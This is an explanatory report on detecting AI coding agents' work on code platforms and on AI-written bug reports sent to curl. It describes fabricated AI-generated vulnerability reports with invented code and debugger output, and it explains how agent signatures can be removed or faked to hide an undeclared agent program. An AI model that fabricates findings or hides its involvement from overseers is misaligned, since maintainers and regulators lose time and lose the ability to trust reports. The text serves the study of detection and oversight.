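# AI agents' pull requests, commits and bug reports on public code platforms, and whether they could reveal an undeclared agent program

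## What a code platform records and what "undeclared" means

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Most of its development takes place on code-hosting platforms, websites that store a project's files, the history of changes and the discussion around them. GitHub is the largest. The people who run a project often know those who send changes only by an account name. Since 2024 AI systems have sent changes too, some from accounts that name the AI product and others through a person's account, with nothing on the page to show that an AI was involved. Much of this activity is public, so researchers use it as evidence of how far AI has spread in programming. The same data could conceivably expose an organization that runs an autonomous AI system it has told nobody about. Whether it could depends first on what the platforms record and who supplies each item.

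### From an edited file to a merged change

A developer wants to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday. She copies the project to her own computer, edits two files and tests the result. None of this is public. She then uses Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, to make a *commit*, which is one recorded change to the project's files. The commit contains the changed lines, a message describing them, and a name, email address and date for both the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who recorded it. So far the commit exists only on her machine, and she can still rewrite any part of it.

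The names and dates on a commit are whatever the sender's computer supplies. Git's online handbook lists the six settings that fill them in, and anyone can change all six. According to *git-commit(1)*, the manual page for Git's commit command, a personal name is only a convention and "has no effect on authentication". The command accepts "last Friday at noon" as a date. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019), a study of a very large archive of public code, relied on commit dates. It granted that people can forge them but followed earlier work in treating forgery as marginal. That seems a fair assumption about ordinary developers, who gain little from a false date, but it is a poor one about somebody with a reason to hide.

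Next the developer uploads the commit to GitHub, using an account with access. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that GitHub chooses the profile shown beside a commit by matching the email address in the commit to the addresses on its accounts. It doesn't use the uploader's login, so a commit can appear under the profile of someone who never touched it. Developers can guard against this by signing commits with a cryptographic key, and GitHub then marks those commits "Verified". By default, an unsigned commit carries no mark, according to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*. A verified mark ties the commit to the holder of a key, but it doesn't show whether that person wrote the lines or had a program write them.

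She now opens a *pull request* (PR), a proposal of one or more commits that the project's maintainers can review and merge or close. A *maintainer* is a person with the right to accept changes to the project. GitHub itself records which account opened the pull request and when, so these two facts are harder to fake than anything inside the commit. Much more becomes visible once the pull request is open. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of pull requests by AI systems, includes titles and descriptions, comments, review verdicts, remarks attached to single lines of code, and a dated list of events such as labels, closures and merges. It also includes each account's creation date and number of followers. In one of its examples, a maintainer's request went to GitHub's own AI system, Copilot, which wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer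 commented, and Copilot answered with a further commit and a reply. Visitors can read that whole exchange, but they cannot see the instructions or failed attempts behind the first commit, or how long it took.

If the maintainers like the repair, one of them merges it into the project. An ordinary merge keeps every commit. Many projects prefer a *squash merge*, which combines all the commits of a pull request into one. GitHub warns that squashing loses information about when specific changes were made and who authored them. Until December 2019, the squashed commit listed whoever opened the pull request as its sole author. Since then, according to GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019), the platform has credited every commit author as a co-author. But the person who merges can edit the message that GitHub proposes, according to GitHub's *About pull request merges*, and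 can therefore delete those credits, perhaps only to keep the history short. A third method, the rebase merge, keeps the commits separate but gives each a new identifier and new committer information, and drops the verification.

The original commits normally stay visible on the pull request's page, so a researcher who collects pull requests can recover details missing from the project's final history. However, *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some commits enter a project without a pull request, and for those the researcher has only the commit itself.

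Some contributions contain no code. An *issue* is a post on a project's page that describes a fault or asks for a feature. It has an author, a date and replies. A security report describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so it normally goes to the maintainers in private, and outsiders see it only after the flaw is fixed, if at all. Some organizations run a *bug bounty*, a program that pays outsiders for reporting such flaws, which gives strangers a reason to send many reports. These reports are mostly prose, and an AI system can write one in seconds, while a maintainer still has to work out whether the flaw exists.

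### Coding agents and their signatures

A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads a project, edits files, runs tests and submits changes with little human input. A code-completion tool, by contrast, suggests the next few lines while a person types. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes two ways an agent's work reaches a project. In the autonomous mode, the agent opens pull requests from its own bot account. In the human-mediated mode, a developer runs the agent locally and submits the result under the developer's account. The work then looks like anyone else's unless the software adds a mark and nobody removes it.

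Such an explicit mark is an *agent signature*: a bot account, a branch name (the label of the working copy that holds the change), or a "Co-Authored-By" line in a message. A *declared agent* is one whose work carries a signature that names it. In the data that Ghaleb used, Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, Cursor appears as committer in 92.5% of its pull requests, and a link with the platform identifies OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so only the lines it appends to its messages identify its work in the dataset. All 458 of its pull requests there contain the "Co-Authored-By" line, but any without its marks would have gone unrecognized.

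Users can switch most of this off. Horikawa and colleagues report that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators disable its own. In Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases, so a jump in signed commits may reflect a new setting rather than a change in habits. Signatures can also suggest an agent where there was none. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) does not attribute a pull request to an agent just because its branch name begins with "codex/" or "cursor/", since any user can choose such a name.

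*Unsigned agent work* is an agent's work that carries no signature. Nobody knows its full extent, but Ghaleb searched 6,618 pull requests that the dataset labels as human and found explicit agent identifiers in 5% of them. That figure covers only the cases in which some trace survived.

### Author, product and operator

Whether an AI wrote a code change, which agent wrote it, and who operates that agent are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Discussions of AI-written code often conflate them.

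It can be hard to establish even whether AI wrote a pull request. The maintainer of open-tv, an open-source media player, closed one as probably AI-generated. It touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits bore no agent signature. The contributor replied that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but Horikawa and colleagues, who describe the dispute, conclude that the available evidence does not resolve it. A pull request can also mix human and AI work. Developers rework an agent's code during review and afterwards, so a label on the whole pull request does not show who wrote each commit.

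"Agent" may mean a product, the company that sells it or the language model inside it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb count products. They treat Google's Jules and Gemini Code Assist as two agents, although one company makes both, and they caution that their categories do not necessarily match companies or models. This complicates identifying a hidden agent, because an organization could build its own system around a model that several commercial products also use. A resemblance to one of those products would then mislead investigators.

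A regulator would most need to identify the *operator*, the person or organization that runs an agent and is responsible for it. A bot account shows which product was used, but many customers may be using that product. A personal account identifies at best a person, who might be a hobbyist or an employee acting on instructions. Writing style is the least helpful evidence, because different operators of the same agent will probably produce much the same text.

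### Two meanings of "undeclared"

In everyday use, "undeclared" means that a developer did not mention using a known tool. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) observes that projects may require disclosure of AI-generated code or restrict particular tools, and that enforcing these rules depends on identifying such code. In these cases the tool's maker advertises it publicly, and the developer's omission may result from a default setting.

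An *undeclared agent program* is an organization's development or use of an autonomous agent that it has not disclosed to those entitled to know, such as a regulator. This is separate from whether the agent's work carries a signature. A company might tell its regulator everything and still turn off the lines that credit the agent in its commits because its engineers find them untidy. A company with a hidden agent might disguise the agent's work with a commercial product's signature. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of a hidden program, and finding a signature does not rule one out.

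An undeclared agent program matters because some proposals would let developers build AI tools but not autonomous general agents, and enforcing such a rule requires ways to notice a breach. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) asks governments to block systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants them to encourage "Tool AI", which may be very capable as long as it avoids that combination and stays under human control. He would enforce this mainly by measuring and setting hard caps on the computation that developers use to train and run AI, helped by the small number of firms that make the specialized chips. Code platforms have no role in his plan. They could at most supply secondary evidence, and proof that an unknown agent wrote some code would not by itself prove a breach, since a coding agent may well count as a permitted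 tool.

### Measuring a detector

When signatures are missing, researchers train programs to recognize agent work from its content. These detectors score each item and flag those above a threshold.

Suppose agents wrote three of ten commits and people wrote the other seven. The *base rate*, the share of all items that belong to the class sought, is 30%, and it does not depend on any test. A detector ranks the ten commits from most to least agent-like, placing the agents' commits first, third and sixth, and flags the top four. Two of those four are agent commits, so its *precision*, the share of flagged items that belong to the class, is 0.5. It flagged two of the three agent commits, so its *recall*, the share of items in the class that it flags, is 0.67.

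*ROC AUC* is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen agent item above a randomly chosen human one. It does not depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The example contains 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of an agent commit and a human commit. The agent commit in first place outranks all seven human ones, the one in third place outranks six, and the one in sixth place outranks four. The agent commit ranks higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.81.

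Adding nine more human commits at the score of each existing one brings the human total to 70 and lowers the base rate to 3 in 73, about 4%. ROC AUC is still 0.81 and recall is still 0.67, but the same threshold now flags 20 human commits along with the two from agents, so precision drops to 0.09. Someone who saw only the ROC AUC would not notice the drop. For this reason, Horikawa and colleagues report precision at the share of agent commits they observed, about 6%. They also test detectors separately on an *unseen agent*, one whose work was absent from the training data. An agent that an organization has kept secret would almost certainly be unseen.

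## Counts of declared agents

Researchers mostly measure how much work agents do on public platforms by counting signatures, or known marks. Searching for these marks takes little effort and can cover millions of projects without anyone reading the code. There are two large counts of this kind, one of pull requests and one of commits and files. They differ so much on which agents are common that neither is an adequate measure of agent activity by itself.

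### Pull requests by five agents

The count of pull requests comes from the AIDev dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They chose five agents and wrote a GitHub search for each. They identified Devin's pull requests by its bot account. For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, they searched for branches whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", and for Copilot they also checked the account name. For Claude Code, they searched the text of pull requests for "Co-Authored-By: Claude". To exclude accidental matches, they started each search at the agent's launch date, or at January 1, 2025 for Copilot and Cursor, whose launch dates they could not find.

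That first version ended on June 22, 2025, with 456,535 pull requests. Codex supplied 90% of them, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks before the cutoff. The current version ends 40 days later, on August 1, 2025, and is twice as large. Li and colleagues give its size as 932,791 pull requests, involving 72,189 developers and 116,211 repositories (a repository holds one project's files and history).

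Most of this work went to projects that few people follow. GitHub users bookmark projects with stars, and only 7,122 pull requests in the first version, or 1.6%, went to repositories with more than 500 stars. Devin opened slightly more of these than Codex (2,729 against 2,686), although Codex opened about 17 times as many as Devin in the full dataset. The number of pull requests is a poor guide to the number of people involved. One developer opened 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after opening 176 without one in three years.

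### Four kinds of trace in commits and files

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, June 2026) provides the other count. It uses World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other platforms. Khosravani and Mockus searched snapshots of the archive from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 for four kinds of trace.

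The clearest way for an agent to declare itself is to use a *bot account*. The agent commits under its own fixed name and email address, so searching for that address finds all of those commits. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had made 7,972 such commits by December 2024.

A *message signature* is a phrase an agent writes into the commit message. Replit, a service that builds apps on request, adds "Generated by Replit", and 385,668 commits in the first snapshot contained those words.

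Some tools put a tag in the author's name. Aider, which developers run from a terminal, appends "(aider)" to the user's name. It has no central account to look up, so Khosravani and Mockus scanned every author name in the archive and found 355 developers with 25,215 tagged commits.

A *configuration file* holds a project's settings or instructions for an agent. A team that uses Copilot may keep one named "copilot-instructions.md", which describes how the project works and what conventions the AI should follow. That file appeared in 92,276 projects, yet Copilot left a mark on fewer than 0.5% of commits. Aider shows the reverse pattern, with only four configuration files in the archive.

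Configuration files are weaker evidence than the other traces, since a team can write one and never use the agent. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude file in the April 2026 snapshot, 63.6% also had at least one commit with Claude's signature. The rest may have turned the signature off, or tried the agent once and stopped using it. A file's name can also suggest the wrong agent. Khosravani and Mockus assign "AGENTS.md" to Codex, but several agents read files of that name. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that the format's own list of users included 19 agents in November 2025.

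### How one agent's count grew thirtyfold

The number of Claude Code commits found depends heavily on which trace is searched for. Khosravani and Mockus first searched the October 2025 snapshot for commits whose author had Anthropic's no-reply email address, and found 28,154. They then searched commit messages for a line naming Claude as co-author or for the words "Generated with Claude Code", and found 21,971 of the same commits and 821,824 others. They put the combined total at 850,157, which is 179 more than the parts add up to, a negligible difference. The email search alone found 3.3% of that total, an undercount by a factor of 30.

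Khosravani and Mockus take this as a case for combining methods, but in their own counts the message search alone accounts for more than 99% of the total, and the account search adds only about 6,000 commits. One method was therefore enough here, provided it was the right one. Researchers could find the right one because Claude Code's marks are public knowledge and anyone can look at examples. They would have no such examples for an agent that nobody has described.

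The larger count also contains more errors. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples totaling 495 items by hand. All the bot-account matches they checked were correct. Message signatures were correct in 75% of cases in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the April 2026 one. Author-name tags were correct in 78.9% and 86.8%, though a search for "Claude" as a display name mostly found people named Claude. The message-signature figures combine several agents and may not apply to Claude Code. If the October rate excluding Replit (77.6%) applied to it, about 190,000 of the commits attributed to it would be false matches, and the account search would still have undercounted its commits by a factor of more than 20.

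### Why the two counts find different agents

Khosravani and Mockus compared their October 2025 results with AIDev for the five agents that AIDev covers.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex ranks first by pull requests but is almost absent from the commits, while Claude Code ranks last by pull requests and second by commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people use the two products. Codex and Cursor run on their makers' servers and deliver finished pull requests, which maintainers often squash, removing the agent's name. Claude Code usually works on a developer's own machine and commits directly, so there is no pull request to include in AIDev.

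That is probably right, but the search terms must account for part of the difference. AIDev identifies Codex by branch name, which commits do not record, so the commit search looked for "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli", phrases that most Codex users may never have produced. Cursor's count of zero is even more doubtful, because Khosravani and Mockus looked for a "[cursor]" tag in author names, whereas Ghaleb usually found Cursor in the separate committer field. GitHub's squash merge carries over commit authors, so an agent named only as committer could be lost in the merge. AIDev's search for Claude Code, in turn, would miss a pull request that credits Claude in its commits but not in its description.

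The two populations also overlap more than the paper's phrase "nearly disjoint" implies. For the months AIDev covers, the commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories and AIDev found it in 1,915. Khosravani and Mockus calculate that AIDev missed 79% of the repositories the commit search found, so about 1,490 appear in both, or nearly four in five of those in AIDev. The two counts share 3,657 repositories for Devin, which opens pull requests and also commits directly. The populations are almost completely separate only for Codex, where the commit search found 37 of AIDev's 84,704 repositories.

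An agent's apparent mix of tasks also depends on whether one counts its pull requests or its direct commits. New features make up 45% of Devin's pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes make up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. The two sets of contributions come from different repositories, so some of the difference may come from the projects. Still, an investigator could not recognize an agent by its mix of tasks without knowing how its operator had deployed it.

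### Growth over time

In the World of Code count, AI-attributed commits rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. This is the count's most quoted trend, but it covers only the 315,426 projects that had at least one AI-attributed commit during the period, so the share for public code as a whole must be lower.

Choosing projects this way also builds some of the rise into the result. Suppose a team makes 100 commits a month and first uses an agent in March, for seven of them. Those seven commits place the project in the group from December on, so it contributes 0% for three months and then 7%. A group of such projects would show a steep rise even if no team already using agents had increased its use. The 6.7% therefore combines new adoption with heavier use, and the published figures do not separate the two.

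Comparisons between snapshots are less reliable, because it is unclear whether the commit counts overlap. Khosravani and Mockus write that the April 2026 figures cover only commits from December 2025 onward, and that they found no commit identifiers in common with the October snapshot. But their table's caption calls the figures "cumulative commit counts", and several rows look cumulative. Replit goes from 312,705 to 314,779, Aider from 195,029 to 196,132, and Google's agent Jules from 209,911 to 215,804. If the April figures covered only new commits, three unrelated products would each have produced almost exactly as many commits in five months as in all the time before, which would be a strange coincidence.

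The monthly volume raises the same doubt. The later column totals 1,772,677 commits, an average of about 355,000 a month over five months, but the paper gives the monthly peak as "over 320,000" and has only about half the usual activity for April. Devin's count, however, falls from 215,998 to 98,493, which suggests the column is not cumulative, since a cumulative count cannot fall unless the archive loses data. Neither reading fits every row, so it is safer not to add the two snapshots together or treat the row-by-row changes as growth or decline. The table also leaves out Copilot's agent, the largest in October with 1,127,201 commits, so the statement that Claude Code wrote half of all AI-attributed commits applies only to the eight agents listed.

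The 1.6% and 6.7% come from commits sorted by month within one snapshot, so this problem affects them less.

Robbes and colleagues instead measured the share of projects that use a coding agent at all. In a sample of 128,018 GitHub projects, as of February 21, 2026, they found traces of agents in the files of 12.08% and in the commits of a further 11.51%. They estimate total adoption at 22.20% to 28.66%. Large, mature projects had adopted agents about as often as small ones. Khosravani and Mockus describe this study as a count of pull requests by bots, but the estimate is based on files and commits. A companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), had put the share at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025, so adoption seems to have grown noticeably in four months.

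In World of Code, the 315,426 projects with an AI-attributed commit amount to about 0.2% of the 180 million repositories, far below a quarter. Much of the difference comes from which projects are counted. World of Code includes copies, school exercises and long-abandoned projects, while studies of adoption tend to sample projects with some following. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), the follow-up by Robbes's team, uses a sampling tool that covers only projects with at least 10 stars. Among new projects of that kind, the team found adoption more than twice as high as before, and strong signs that its search still missed some.

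### Signatures that vanish and signatures that mislead

Users can change other marks besides credit lines. Robbes and colleagues note that Codex lets users choose the prefix it gives to branches. AIDev identifies Codex's work only by the default prefix, so it misses developers who choose another one, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

If a team stores Claude Code's settings file with its project, the file reveals the agent even when a setting in it suppresses the credit line. The follow-up study also collects each project's ".gitignore", a list of files that Git should leave out. This list may name an agent's files even though the files themselves never reach the platform. These traces can help detect agents when users are careless, but someone who wanted to hide an agent could remove them too.

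False signatures are the opposite problem, and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code produced many of them in 2026. Its release notes, *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), introduce a setting that adds a co-author line to commits with AI-generated code. The setting had three values: off (the default), on for code from Copilot's chat or agent mode, and on for all AI-generated code, including autocompleted lines. It applied only to commits made inside the editor, so the same person using the same AI could leave a signature on some commits and not on others.

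In April Microsoft changed that default at the proposal of one of its product managers. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the editor then credited Copilot on commits that people had written without it, even where they had disabled it. Microsoft reversed the change after developers complained. Its release notes document the original default, but the notes for Visual Studio Code (2026) version 1.119, from May 6, do not mention the reversal, so a researcher who relied on the official notes could easily miss the episode.

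Some of these false signatures are now part of projects' permanent histories. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, keeps its code on its own platform. One entry there, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, is a request to remove a Copilot co-author line that the editor had accidentally added to a commit. Most developers who received such a line probably never noticed it, and few of those who did would rewrite a project's history to remove it.

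### GitHub's own figures

GitHub can see more than outside researchers, and it reports volumes far larger than either count, but its figures are hard to compare with one another. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text for the same 986 million, although a push is an upload that may contain many commits. In April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, gave the 2025 total as 1 billion commits and the rate at that time as 275 million a week, which comes to 14 billion a year (statement reproduced on Willison's blog, 2026).

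A later Tom's Hardware headline, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, gives a figure of 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier. That implies about 1.2 billion a month a year earlier, more than GitHub had reported for all of 2025. The Tom's Hardware figure and GitHub's 2025 total must count different things, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful growth rate.

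The pull-request figures are more consistent. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), was published on October 28 and described record activity. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests for the twelve months to September 30. In September, agents wrote the first drafts of 110 million pull requests. The share of pull requests drafted this way had risen from 17% in March to more than 40%, a figure that Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) also reports. The March count of these pull requests was about a sixth of September's, which agrees with the 17 million in the notes to an interview with Daigle on the podcast AI & I.

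If the 17 million pull requests that GitHub attributed to agents in March were 17% of the total, people and unrecognized agents opened about 83 million others. In September they opened at most 165 million, and close to that if the recognized agents' share was only just above 40%. So the pull requests that GitHub does not attribute to agents may have nearly doubled in six months. New users and people who write faster with AI help could explain some of the growth, but these pull requests also include those from unrecognized agents, which may be a sizable part of the total.

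The research counts are already old and much smaller than these totals. The 110 million pull requests that agents started in one month are more than 100 times the total in AIDev. The peak in World of Code, some 320,000 AI-attributed commits a month, is about 0.03% of the volume that Daigle reported in April. GitHub's totals may include private projects, which outsiders cannot count, and humans made an unknown number of the commits missing from the World of Code figure. Even so, the gap is too large for World of Code to be used to estimate the total.

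### What a lower bound is worth

Khosravani and Mockus call their combined count a lower bound, since agents surely made commits that no search found. Strictly, it is a lower bound only after false matches are subtracted, and that correction is not trivial, because one in four message signatures in the October sample was wrong. For Claude Code, missed commits seem to far outnumber false matches. That is much less certain for Copilot in the spring of 2026, because the editor was adding Copilot's signature to human work.

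The bound also applies only to agents on the researchers' list. AIDev searched for five agents, and the first World of Code table covers twelve. Robbes and colleagues used a list of traces from more than 50 agents, compiled in their earlier work. An agent that a company built for itself and never advertised is on none of these lists, so its count would be zero however many commits it had made.

Subtracting declared agents' commits from the total also does not measure human work, because the remaining commits come from people and unsigned agents in unknown proportion. A detector trained on those commits as "human" examples may therefore learn from mislabeled agent work. Ghaleb, for example, found agent marks in pull requests labeled human.

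The counts show that ordinary, declared use of agents is very common. By early 2026, more than a fifth of the projects that Robbes and colleagues sampled had some trace of an agent, including projects from established organizations, and GitHub's figures suggest much wider use since. Evidence that an organization's public code came from an AI would therefore hardly distinguish it from other organizations. An investigator would also need some reason to think that the AI was not a product anyone can buy.

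## AI-written bug reports at curl and other projects

AI-written bug reports rarely name the tool used to write them, so nobody can count them by searching for signatures. The evidence comes from the maintainers who read them. The fullest record comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. With that many installations, he and his team can't ignore a report that might be true.

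Stenberg's opinion of AI-written reports has changed a great deal. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), he complained that people hoping for a reward were sending him bug reports that chatbots had made up. By the autumn of 2026, he wrote in *ignore the slop*, made-up reports had practically stopped, although all of the hundreds of reports that had arrived in the preceding months involved AI.

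### The first complaint

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty through HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports for companies and projects. By January 2024 it had received 415 reports. The team confirmed 64 of them (15%) as security flaws, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% were useless, but Stenberg could usually discard them quickly. He worried that AI made useless reports look better, so they took longer to discard.

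One of Stenberg's examples arrived on the morning of December 28, 2023. The sender claimed that curl's code for WebSocket connections had a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The English was good, the report included a proposed fix, and the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw. He asked where it was, got several invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies. But he warned against dismissing a report just because it seemed AI-written, since people with limited English may use AI to describe a real flaw.

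### A convincing false report

The report that exhausted his patience was *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), which a user called evilginx submitted on May 4, 2025. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol for fetching web pages, can carry many streams of data at once. The report claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by telling it that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, and that this might let the attacker run code on the victim's machine.

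The report looked professional. It included a patch for a test server, a script to launch the attack, commands for examining the crash in a debugger, and a rule for detecting the attack on a network. The details were also consistent with each other. The server script sends long runs of the letter A, and according to the report, a processor register then contains 4141414141414141, which is eight As in the numeric code computers use for letters. Security researchers look for that kind of pattern because it suggests that an attacker's data has overwritten memory.

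According to Stenberg's slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), the function the report blamed did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. In hindsight, the label "Expected Output" on the debugger's response was a hint that nobody had run the debugger. *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone*, a post about this report, adds that the report was too vague about the steps for the developers to reproduce the fault. The post also suggests that other projects had paid the same user for similar reports.

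Stenberg told an audience at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that he had wasted far too much time on this report, but he did not say how many hours (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report took three or four people half an hour apiece, and sometimes up to three hours apiece, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. He had counted eight bad reports in the week before he wrote. Some of the seven people on the security team might have only three hours a week for curl, and a single false report could use up that time.

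In RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg said that before AI, a bug report with any substance meant its author had spent time thinking and testing, so the effort of reporters and maintainers was roughly balanced.

### The form, the bans and the list

Four AI-generated reports reached curl in the week of the HTTP/3 report, according to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports*. Stenberg then announced two measures in a statement that Willison reproduces. Reporters would have to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report, and anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions. The team would also immediately ban anyone who sent *AI slop*, the maintainers' term for low-value AI output that nobody has properly checked.

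Brockmeier writes that the form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Admitting it led to extra questions and perhaps a ban, which people could avoid by lying unless the team could show that their answer was false.

Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but Stenberg considered this a mild threat to established users and no threat to new ones. Public shaming worked better, though not well enough. His published list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (2025), grew from 21 entries in July 2025 to 36 by late November.

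People kept suggesting that curl charge a fee for each report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. He ended the bounty instead, on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in payments, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Much of that money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate project that had paid curl's rewards for years. This probably explains why The Stack found only $16,300 in payments on curl's HackerOne profile.

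In that announcement, Stenberg said that more than 15% of reports were confirmed in earlier years, but less than 5% in 2025. He blamed the fall partly on slop, but also said that reporters might have found the easy flaws in the bounty's first years, and that some put more effort into arguing that a finding was critical than into helping to fix it. The fall is therefore a poor measure of how much AI use had grown.

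It is also hard to say what ending the bounty achieved. According to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of February 12, fewer reports were arriving, but slop had already appeared in the new inbox on GitHub. The project had moved its reports there from HackerOne when it dropped the reward, so either change could explain the fall. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without a reward. Among many other complaints, Stenberg's *curl security moves again* notes that GitHub's private reporting feature gave him no way to publish rejected reports or to label some of them as slop for later research.

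### Genuine flaws found with AI

In May 2025 Stenberg said he had not seen a single valid report made with AI help. The first valid one came on August 11 from Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for unknown security flaws. In September a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, most found with an AI code analyzer called ZeroPath. Rogers later sent two more lists, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent about 20 more items, which brought the total above 400. Curl merged about 50 fixes from the first list alone. Stenberg was surprised that the tools found so much, since his team already ran several conventional analyzers and fixed every warning they gave.

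By the time Stenberg spoke at FOSDEM in February 2026, AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that every other method had missed. They could detect, for example, when a comment did not match the code beneath it. Stenberg still wanted a capable person to check which findings were real and mattered.

AI was behind both the worst and the best bug reports that curl was handling in December 2025. In the week to December 13, curl received six reports, of which two were clearly slop and one described a real flaw. It then had three confirmed flaws waiting for publication, all discovered by AI-powered tools, according to *Daniel's week* of December 13. Twelve more reports came in the week to December 20 and nine in the week to December 27. One of those 21 was genuine, so about one in fourteen reports over the three weeks was valid.

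AI companies then began to offer their models to open-source projects. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Mythos, to selected organizations because it was good at finding security flaws, and offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted and signed a contract, but never got access. Someone who already had the model scanned curl for him instead and sent him the results on May 6. Of the five security flaws listed as confirmed, his team accepted one as a security flaw, of low severity. Three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The results also included about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives.

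Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, though he maintained that AI analyzers in general were far better than older ones. But the scan was a hard test, because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, leaving few easy finds. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits got a similar result after a week of work, apparently with OpenAI's models. The engineer found 22 issues, of which *Daniel's week* of June 12 counts one as a confirmed flaw.

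Anthropic's later service for open-source projects, OSS Scanner, has found a much more serious flaw, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. An Anthropic employee used the service to report it on September 15. The curl project rated the flaw's severity as high, for only the third time since 2021, and moved up its next release to October 14. That release would fix twenty-two flaws, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026).

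After enrolling in the same service, curl received 45 reports of supposed security flaws in one email on November 5. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report suggested a patch that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to claim a vulnerability, and he may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial.

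### More reports, and better ones

After curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, both the number and quality of reports rose. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as flaws was back at 15–16%. In *The pressure*, he wrote that by late spring curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as security flaws |
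|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415 in total, under 2 a week | 15% |
| 2025 | 2 to 4 a week | below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 a week | 15–16% |

The share of reports that describe an ordinary bug has also grown, averaging about 43% earlier in 2026, up from 19% in the first period. If the confirmed share has stayed near 15%, more than half of this year's reports have described a real fault in curl, compared with a third before 2024.

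By November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 security flaws that year, nearly as many as were found through the bug bounty in almost seven years. Some of the 81 came from scans and audits that curl had agreed to, so not all were reports from strangers. Aisle's engineers found 35 published flaws over the past year or so, more than any other group has ever found in the project.

Stenberg credits better tools for the change. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he said that HackerOne had done nothing new that could explain it and that other projects had seen the same change. Ending the bounty may have helped by driving away people who only wanted money, but it can't explain why the remaining reports became so much better than those of 2024, when the bounty was still running.

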